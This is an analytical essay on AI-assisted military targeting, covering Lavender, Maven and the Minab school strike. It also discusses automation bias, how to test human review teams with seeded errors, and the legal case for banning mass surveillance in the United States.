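The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, answered the media reports in a statement last updated on 19 October 2026. They say it is "completely false" that such systems select strike targets autonomously or that forces use them to carry out strikes in breach of international law. They describe Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and say it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. Under their procedures, an entry in the database can't be the only basis for a target. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding, and an operational commander decides on the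 strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them "at least partially consonant" and says the real dispute is about what happened after the machine's initial analysis. The army's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks of a war. The accounts could both be accurate if the rules required an independent assessment and, in practice, that assessment was a 20-second check of the target's sex.

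| Claim | Who makes it | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and analysts use it | The officers and the army | Both sides agree |
| It marked up to 37,000 men | Four unnamed officers | The army denies that it is a list of people to attack |
| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | Unnamed officers | The army has published no records of review times |
| About 10 per cent of the marked people were wrong | Unnamed officers, citing a check by hand | The army has published no results of the check |
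| Analysts assess every target independently | The army | The army has published its rules in outline, but no evidence of compliance |

Fortune said it could not verify the officers' claims. Six first-hand accounts that agree on the main points are still substantial evidence, especially because the six were describing their own conduct. But the accounts aren't proof, and they don't show how common the 20-second review was or how many people died as a result.

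### What 20 seconds and 10 per cent add up to

One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 entries would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 6,170 hours, and an army would need 30 officers to finish in the same 26 days, which is not many for a large intelligence service. The officer in the Guardian's report handled "dozens" of targets a day, and three dozen at 20 seconds each take 12 minutes. Unless he had a great deal of other work, his caseload does not explain why the reviews were so short.

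If 10 per cent of the 37,000 entries were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. This assumes that the 10 per cent is the share of people marked by Lavender who were wrongly marked, which is what checking a sample of the list would measure. The 1 per cent in the earlier invented example was a share of all civilians.

The figure of 3,700 is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, of whom 270 were correctly identified, chance alone could put the true accuracy between about 86 and 93 per cent, which means between 2,600 and 5,100 wrong entries. If the army later lowered the cut-off, the result of the original sample would no longer apply. The calculation also counts only wrong entries, not deaths. The officers said that the army often attacked the men at home at night, with their families present, so an attack based on any entry, wrong or correct, could kill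 several people.

### How a school passed every check

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, including the school in Minab. Counts of the dead at the school differ, but *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts them at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The article, a Bloomberg investigation, draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. It is the fullest account so far of how people and software were each involved in choosing a target.

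The error predated the war. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. An image from 1 December 2025 in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the walled-off building. A US analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged a remark, but in a system not connected to the main military database that planners use for targeting. That database continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

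Planners loaded that entry into Maven along with many others, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Staff used to need several hours to prepare such lists. People involved in the inquiry said that much of the work took several minutes with Maven. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports from the same investigation that over 1,000 targets went through renewed assessment and approval within days, although staff previously had weeks or months for such work.

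About three dozen people took part in reviewing the target between the first intelligence entry and the launch, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. They documented each step. Specialists estimated the civilian harm, and the responsible commander had to decide whether the intelligence was sufficient and the precautions adequate, and answered yes to both. This process would have satisfied a rule that required human approval, or even several signed approvals.

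Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, but nobody has explained why. According to the Los Angeles Times article, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. The staff were apparently relying on a safeguard that did not exist, so they had less reason to check the site themselves.

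Defence Secretary Hegseth had recently cut another safeguard, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. A review was not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have led to a warning.

Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* give a simpler explanation, blaming the people who curated the data. The article notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. GZERO Media warns that AI gets blamed even where nobody has shown that anyone used it. These are fair corrections to the idea that a machine decided to bomb a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to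 the Minab school strike* also finds no support for that idea in the reporting. But people entered the wrong data and other people trusted the software to catch the error, and correcting the database entry would fix only the first of these failures.

### What is not public about human review

The Pentagon opened its full inquiry in March 2026. By September it had been nearly complete for months, according to the officials. Hegseth's advisers then told staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed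 services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon can postpone that deadline by continuing to call the inquiry "ongoing".

An independent fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council published its findings in September. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects this assessment. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

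In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) appeared later that month. Even a clear yes would tell them little, given the three dozen people involved. To judge whether those people were deciding, an investigator would need to know:

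- how long each reviewer spent on the file
- whether anyone opened a recent image of the site
- what share of Maven's proposals reviewers rejected that week, and for what reasons
- whether the lawyers saw the evidence itself or a summary of it.

The last item matters because Military Times reports that the Claude model inside Maven ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is right, a lawyer may have been reading a legal argument written by the same system that recommended the target. The same article cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. That figure has little to do with Minab, where the problem was an old record about a building, but it is a reason to find out the rejection rate for other targets.

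The armed forces may not have all of this information. After US air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official spoke proudly of AI's role in finding the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If a military can't tell whether software contributed to a strike, it can hardly know how carefully someone checked what the software contributed.

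### Why careful people accept wrong answers

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lavender's reviewers, as the officers describe them, were at risk of errors of commission. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence seem to have made an error of omission.

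The best-known military cases are the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Britain's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats and spent too little time on false alarms. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the missile launched in response killed the pilot.

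Operators can press a button within a minute but can't investigate in that time, so the Tornado's crew might have died even if the operators had been thoroughly sceptical. The shootdowns therefore can't show how much of the failure came from trust in the machine and how much from time pressure, missing information and poor classification rules. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers can give a machine's advice to one group and not to another.

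In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a flight simulator, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though their working instruments showed it was wrong. These were students in a simulator, with far less training than a targeting officer.

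In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. Participants could change their answers after seeing a recommendation. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer more likely to over-rely on AI than no course at all. The sample represents the general public, though, and the task had no real consequences.

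Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a smaller trial with professionals, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult sound advice from a language model, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors had a little over 12 minutes per case on average, more than 30 times as long as the reviews that the Israeli officer described.

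None of these experiments measures how often a targeting officer accepts a wrong target, so their percentages can't be applied to Gaza or Iran. They do show that intelligent people often follow a machine even when they have contrary evidence available, and that training does not reliably prevent this. An armed force that says its reviewers are less prone to this can test whether they are.

### How to test a review team

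In a seeded-error test, testers mix known wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. A wrong recommendation might be a school with an outdated military label, or a man whose name matches a militant's. Airports use a similar method, in which security software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. The reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are seeded. The test should run on a copy of the system, or behind a technical block that stops any seeded case from reaching a weapon, because a reviewer who misses one has approved an attack on civilians.

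If a team rejects 180 of 200 seeded errors in a hypothetical test, its rejection rate is 90 per cent. Another 200 errors would give a slightly different result, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the team's true rate runs from about 85 to 93 per cent. If the team rejected 18 of 20 errors, the rate would also be 90 per cent, but the interval would run from about 70 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a good team from a mediocre one.

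The share of seeded errors that a team rejects is informative only alongside the share of correct recommendations it rejects, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every seeded error and be useless. Suppose this team rejects 5 per cent of correct targets, and the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The team would approve 10 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, so a little over 1 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent if it approved everything.

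The average can also conceal the failure that matters most. These invented results add up to the same 180 out of 200:

| Type of seeded error | Cases | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates | 60 | 59 | 98% |
| Civilian vehicle labelled as military | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Person confused with someone of the same name | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Building whose record is out of date | 30 | 15 | 50% |

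This team would have had an even chance of stopping the strike on Minab, despite its overall score of 90 per cent. Testers should therefore include every kind of error that has killed civilians before, and report the score for each kind separately.

*Independent evidence.* Such a weak spot probably arises because reviewers check the software's proposal against the database it came from. Suppose that each of three reviewers catches 80 per cent of errors. If they work from separate sources, all three miss an error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. If they all read the same record and make the same mistakes, 20 per cent of errors get through. Testers can plant an error that is visible only in a recent photograph or another agency's file, then check which reviewers open that source. In Minab, the note from 2019 was in an unconnected system, so a reviewer would have had to know that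 system existed to find it.

*Time per case.* The system's logs show how long a file was open, but a long time proves little because the officer may have been doing something else. Testers learn more by varying the time. They could randomly assign half the cases a limit of ten minutes and the other half a limit of 20 seconds. If the rejection rate drops from 90 to 30 per cent at the faster pace, the commander knows how much the shorter limit reduces rejections. If it stays at 90 per cent, the case against quick reviews is weaker.

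*Workload.* A team that performs well on 20 cases in the morning may not do so on the 200th case of a night shift. The test has to run at the pace the army expects in the opening days of a war, and testers should compare the team's performance in the first and last hours of a shift.

Even a well-designed test probably overstates how well the team will perform in war. People look harder when mistakes are common, so reviewers are more alert in a test where one case in five is wrong than when checking a real list where one in 50 is. Testers could seed errors at the lower rate, but they would then need 10,000 cases to include 200 errors, and the test would have to run alongside routine work for weeks. Reviewers in an exercise are also not under fire, and no superior is demanding large numbers of targets by a deadline. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the team will cope in war,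 though a bad one is strong evidence that it won't.

Unlike a signature, a test with seeded errors can show whether reviewers' approval depends on the facts. It deliberately changes the facts to check the philosophers' tracking condition, which is that a system's behaviour would change if the facts did. If reviewers approve the school as readily as the barracks next door, their approval does not depend on what the building is. The minimum rejection rate is a separate decision for whoever writes the requirement.

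### Whether speed or better software solves the problem

Armed forces have good reasons to want fast targeting. A mobile missile launcher may leave its hiding place within minutes, and people die if it fires before it is hit. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran were ten times as many as were possible before Maven. US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to shoot back.

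This argument is strongest for targets that move or are about to fire, and it hardly applies to a building that had stood in the same place for years. Someone could have compared photographs of the Minab site in January, or in 2024, without delaying the attack. A rule could allow quick approval of a launcher in the open but require a recent image for every fixed target.

If Maven does in minutes what used to take hours, staff could also use the time saved to check targets. In Iran, the military reportedly chose to strike more targets instead. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is now "exceedingly small" and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets in Iran was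 mostly exhausted, though the war was still going on. This weakens the claim that the pace was a military necessity, although it does not prove that a slower campaign would have succeeded. A slower start would at least have left time to check the fixed sites.

Another argument for AI is that it can catch human mistakes. People overlooked the walls and the football pitch in Minab for years, but software can compare every new image of every listed site with the previous one without tiring. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises later Bloomberg reporting, adds that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a flag helps only if someone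 acts on it.

The idea is sound, but "some anomalies" is not a detection rate, because it leaves out how many the software missed. There is also reason to doubt what current models can see. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that when the evaluation company Vals gave AI models public satellite images of the Minab site, the models marked the school as a military target, in the worst case in more than two thirds of trials. This was a simplified test of general models, not of Maven's new functions, for which no comparable results are public.

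Adding a software check may also make human reviewers less careful. Suppose reviewers working alone let 10 per cent of errors through. The army adds software that catches 80 per cent of errors, leaving the reviewers to catch the rest. If they stay as alert as before, they miss a tenth of the remaining 20 per cent, so 2 per cent of all errors get through. But if they assume that a target without a warning is correct, and now catch only 40 per cent of the errors that reach them, 12 per cent get through, which is more than without the software. In this example, the software reduces errors only if the reviewers catch more than half of those it misses. Some staff wrongly assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence, which suggests that the danger is real.

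The seeded-error test can settle this for a particular team. Testers run the same set of errors with the machine check on and off, and separately examine the cases where the software doesn't flag the error. The same comparison, unlike Palantir's assurances or its critics' suspicions, would show whether Maven's new functions have made a repeat of Minab less likely.

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody questioned, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those assumptions faster. He also said that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for functions that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Checking two photographs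 of the same building, taken a few years apart, might have saved the children in Minab, but nobody appears to have asked Maven for this check until after the strike.

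## Weighing the case for a ban on mass surveillance

An officer who reviews a proposed target sees only the end of a process that may have begun with the phone records of a whole city. A ban on mass surveillance would apply at the start of that process. Much of the recent argument concerns the United States, where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the question public in February 2026.

### What AI changes

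Surveillance used to need so many people that cost limited it even where the law did not. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of about 16 million, and had even more informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need almost 1.9 million employees.

Phones and computers made it cheap to collect communications long before current AI, but somebody still had to read or listen to them. Software can now transcribe, translate and summarise calls, and pick out those on a given subject. An agency whose analysts could read only a tiny fraction of what it collected can now have software go through all of it.

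AI also makes it easier to build the profiles that Amodei warned of. Location data usually identifies a phone by an advertising number rather than its owner's name. But a phone that is at the same address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there, and a property register or marketing file can supply the name. Its other stops may show which church, clinic or union office the owner visits, and nearby phones suggest whom the owner meets. An investigator could always do this for one person, but software can do it for everyone in the data and keep the profiles up to date. Amodei was describing what the law permits, and did not allege that the Pentagon was already building such profiles.

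Ordinary database software can match a phone to an address without AI. AI helps most when the records are photographs, voices or free text, and when officials want a prediction, such as who is likely to organise a protest. Errors are also hardest to notice in those predictions.

### When the US government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause. The protection therefore depends on what counts as a search.

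In two cases from the 1970s, *Miller* and *Smith*, the Supreme Court held that people had no protected expectation of privacy in cheques held by their bank or in the phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily given this information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly to smartphones, very little would be protected, since some company holds a record of almost everything people do on them.

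The U.S. Supreme Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government conducts a search when it obtains a week or more of records showing which phone masts someone's phone has used. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google hand over the locations of phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Google logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and its records could indicate which floor the phone was on.

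The Court held that the police had conducted a search, rejecting the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as one. It reasoned partly that officers who can pick any two hours from a complete archive still have access to the whole archive. The data in this case had also shown people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

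### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

Intelligence agencies work under different rules. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government must generally show a special court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the court instead approves, for up to a year, the procedures by which agencies choose targets and handle and search the data. American communications companies must then help collect the data.

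*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of about 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies also collect the American's side of the exchange. The FBI can then search the database for that American without a warrant.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) criticises this plan in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. In early December the defence bill was in doubt, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).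 If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to seek a separate order for each target it used to reach under Section 702.

Ending a surveillance law may move some of the work to a programme that involves no judge. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover, chiefly collection abroad, and no court approves this collection. The order lets agencies keep information about "US persons" (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations) only in listed categories and under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. In June 2026 two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Section 702.

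Under Defense Department Manual 5240.01, last rewritten in 2016, military intelligence staff may collect information about US persons only if an authorised mission requires it, so an analyst can't legally look up a neighbour out of curiosity. Staff must also consider extra safeguards when a collection is unusually large or sensitive. But the categories they may collect include "publicly available" information, which the manual defines to include information the public can buy. The mission requirement still applies, but no judge has to agree that it is met.

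### Buying the data instead

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal records. The digital-rights group EFF traces this data from apps through two brokers, Venntel and Babel Street, to federal agencies. Venntel's parent company claims to have location data on more than 150 million devices, according to *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (2023) reports that brokers also sell communications, biometric and number-plate records to police and intelligence agencies, some of which have spent tens of millions of dollars on multi-year contracts.

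The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has confirmed that it uses such data. *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says* (Stare Into The Lights My Pretties) quotes a memo in which the agency wrote that it does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for "commercially available data". The reasoning is that *Carpenter* concerned data the government had demanded, whereas a broker sells willingly. Some companies cannot legally sell certain data directly to the government, but the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, points out that they can sell it to a broker, who resells it to the government.

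Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* settled whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that after *Chatrie* it makes little sense for location data to lose its protection because an agency paid for it. But they do not expect the courts to settle the question quickly. Agencies keep the purchases secret, so the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, and *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court seven years after the police got their warrant.

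| How a US agency obtains the data | Outside approval needed |
|---|---|
| Police make a company hand over phone locations | Generally a warrant |
| Agencies collect a foreign target's messages through US companies under Section 702, including messages to Americans | A court approves the procedures each year; no warrant to search for an American |
| Agencies collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333 | No court; the Attorney General approves the procedures |
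| An agency buys phone locations from a broker | None that the Supreme Court has required so far |

A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence completed a study of the data that intelligence agencies buy in January 2022, and the director's office released a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found that the data had real intelligence value but could also expose sensitive facts about nearly anyone and enable blackmail, stalking and harassment. It observed that billions of people now carry tracking devices in the form of smartphones, which the government could never have ordered them to do. The panel recommended that agencies catalogue what they buy, which suggests that no complete list existed.

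Constitutions limit governments because governments can arrest people and order air strikes. This is a reason to forbid government agencies to buy personal records from data brokers, even if advertisers can still buy them. Defenders of these purchases can point out that a foreign government may also buy the same records, so it seems odd to forbid them only to the agencies that protect the public. That is a good reason to regulate the brokers as well.

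### Power over opponents, and silence

A profile of every citizen gives officials power over people who have committed no crime. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that threatened to expose his private life. The bureau had to target King first, then assign agents to him. With profiles of everyone, officials can choose an opponent after the data has been collected and search years of that person's past.

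There is recent evidence of misuse too. FBI analysts improperly searched the Section 702 database for information on politicians, the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 Capitol riot, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. The searches involved people on both sides of American politics, so the risk does not depend on which party governs. They show that staff with access to such a database sometimes break the rules for using it, though not that officials used the results to punish anyone.

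People may also censor themselves because they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. Reading these articles is legal, so the drop is the kind of harm that critics predict. But page views measure fear only indirectly, and interest in these subjects may have fallen for other reasons.

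The argument about association has a stronger legal basis. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to disclose its membership list, because disclosure would expose members to reprisals and deter others from joining. An agency with location data can compile much the same list by checking which phones were at a meeting, without sending the organisation a demand that it could challenge in court.

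### How an accurate system flags 330,000 innocent people

In a hypothetical country of 330 million people, 3,300 are planning a serious attack. Software examines everyone's records, detects 99 per cent of the real threats and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of innocent people. A real system would probably do much worse.

- Real threats flagged: 3,300 × 0.99 = 3,267
- Innocent people flagged: 329,996,700 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000
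- Share of flags that are correct: 3,267 ÷ (3,267 + 330,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Real threats are even rarer here than fighters were in the earlier wartime example, so about 99 in 100 flagged people are innocent. If the software runs every month and its errors fall on people at random, it will flag about 3.9 million innocent people at least once in a year. If it makes the same mistakes each time, the total stays at 330,000, but those people remain under suspicion permanently.

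The same software works far better when investigators already have grounds for suspicion. Suppose they apply it to 10,000 people with links to known attackers, and 1,000 of these are threats. It flags 990 threats and nine innocent people, so 99 per cent of the flags are correct. But this search can't find the 2,300 threats outside the group. Supporters of a ban should admit that this is a real drawback of requiring individual grounds.

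Defenders of mass screening reply that a flag only starts an inquiry, and that people will clear the innocent before anything happens to them. Human review would help, but at ten hours per file, the 333,000 files would occupy about 1,700 analysts for a year. If the analysts confirmed 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the innocent people, they would be left with about 2,940 threats and 16,500 innocent people. Only 15 per cent of the confirmed suspects would be real threats. For even half of them to be real, the analysts would have to clear more than 99 per cent of the innocent people. Automation bias makes that unlikely, especially if each file begins with the computer's reasons for suspicion.

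Even a perfect review intrudes on innocent people's privacy, because an analyst has to read about their movements, messages and friends to clear them. Human checks can prevent wrongful arrests, but in this example they would also require the government to investigate 330,000 people without good cause.

### From surveillance file to target list

Officials say Section 702 contributed to the drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022. Few supporters of a ban would object to this use of surveillance, since he was a known individual and the agencies had strong grounds for following him.

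A further concern is that governments can reuse data about people who were never under suspicion. *A Fourth Amendment Loophole?* examines Muslim Pro, a prayer app whose users' location data reportedly reached the US military through brokers. The military said it used such data for counterterrorism, which people checking prayer times could hardly have expected. No public evidence shows that this data led to a particular strike.

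A rule that limits how agencies use a database can weaken in an emergency. If the records exist, a commander under attack will want to use them, and a lawyer may find a way to permit it. A rule against collecting the records is more robust because it leaves nothing to search. This is the best reason for a ban to cover collection as well as use, at least for data on people who are not under suspicion. Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly used surveillance data on almost everyone in Gaza, shows what can happen when no such rule applies.

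### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

In February 2026 the Pentagon replied to Amodei that it needed no further restriction. *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026) quotes the spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in using AI for "mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled this was unlawful retaliation.

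Parnell was right about some forms of surveillance, such as recording all domestic phone calls, which the government cannot lawfully do without court orders. But US statutes do not generally forbid agencies from buying Americans' location data, and no court has settled whether the Constitution does. If Parnell meant to include bulk purchases of this data and AI analysis of it, his department would lose nothing by accepting an explicit ban. If he did not, his assurance does not cover the practice that Amodei had singled out. Either way, his reply is no reason to reject a ban, though it is a reason to define "mass surveillance" carefully.

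### Does intelligence work need everyone's data?

The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). This is evidence that the programme is useful, although the figure does not show how much of that information agencies could have obtained in other ways. It is weaker evidence that mass surveillance is useful, because the programme, however broad, requires agencies to designate each target by an identifier such as an email address or phone number, and its 350,000 or so targets are a very small part of the world's population.

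A better argument for bulk data is that agencies can't name every dangerous person in advance. After an attack, investigators want to know whom the attacker called in the previous months, which requires someone to have kept the records. After 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected most Americans' call records in bulk and stored them centrally. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified files, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year, leaving the records with the phone companies and requiring the government to get a court's approval to request specific ones.

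The board's finding is the strongest evidence against the claim that security depends on collecting everyone's data, because it concerns a real programme that ran for years. The finding is limited because the NSA had only call records, and current AI might extract more from richer data. But anyone who wants to collect such data on a whole population should have to provide evidence of the benefit, and the call-records programme did not yield that evidence. The later arrangement also shows that investigators can search past records without the government holding them.

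### Would anyone obey a ban?

Sceptics say that a ban restrains only governments that intend to obey it. One version of this objection is that China will go on watching its own citizens whatever the United States does. But watching Americans in response would give the United States no military advantage, so the usual logic of an arms race hardly applies. The objection is stronger for intelligence about foreign armed forces, which a ban on mass surveillance need not cover.

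The other version is about officials who break rules in secret. The FBI's own figures, cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, suggest that rules can still change what agencies do. Its searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. During that period, Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. But outsiders cannot easily confirm the figures. According to an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), the government has deliberately disabled the bodies meant to oversee the programme.

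A ban would give staff and suppliers a clear reason to refuse to carry out secret surveillance, and give a court or a later Congress a rule to enforce, even though it would not stop a determined president from ordering it. Purchases are easier to police than secret interception, because an agency that buys data needs a budget, a contract and an invoice. The risk of secret orders is therefore a stronger argument for adding independent inspection to a ban than for having no ban.

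### Foreign and occupied civilians

American protections against surveillance mostly cover only citizens and residents. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The warrant rule that campaigners want Congress to add to Section 702 would likewise apply only to searches for Americans.

There are reasons to treat foreigners differently. A government that spies on its own voters can use the results to stay in power, but it usually cannot arrest people abroad or decide who wins their elections. States also need intelligence about foreign threats and cannot ask a foreign court for a warrant.

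But errors can be more dangerous abroad. The hypothetical wartime list was more accurate than the domestic one, with almost a third of its flags correct. Yet an innocent person flagged in a war zone may be targeted with a missile, rather than interviewed or searched as an innocent American might be. The arguments about error and targeting therefore apply to foreigners at least as strongly as to citizens.

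Human rights law gives foreigners some protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has joined, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy. The US government has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its territory, but the UN committee responsible for the treaty rejects that reading.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case that began after the Snowden disclosures, the European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception but required safeguards throughout the process. It accepted that states may need bulk interception to discover unknown threats. A body independent of the government must authorise the interception before it begins, officials must assess at each stage whether their measures are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the process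 and review it afterwards. The court found that Britain's former system violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. The system also failed to protect journalists' confidential material adequately.

The judgment therefore counts against an absolute ban on bulk interception. The court also considered the intrusion more serious as agencies move from intercepting traffic to selecting and examining particular people's messages. That reasoning supports strict limits on AI, since software can examine everyone's messages at the stage where analysts could once examine only a few. In 2023 the court held in *Wieder and Guarnieri* that people living outside Britain could also complain about interception carried out there. Neither judgment binds the United States or Israel.

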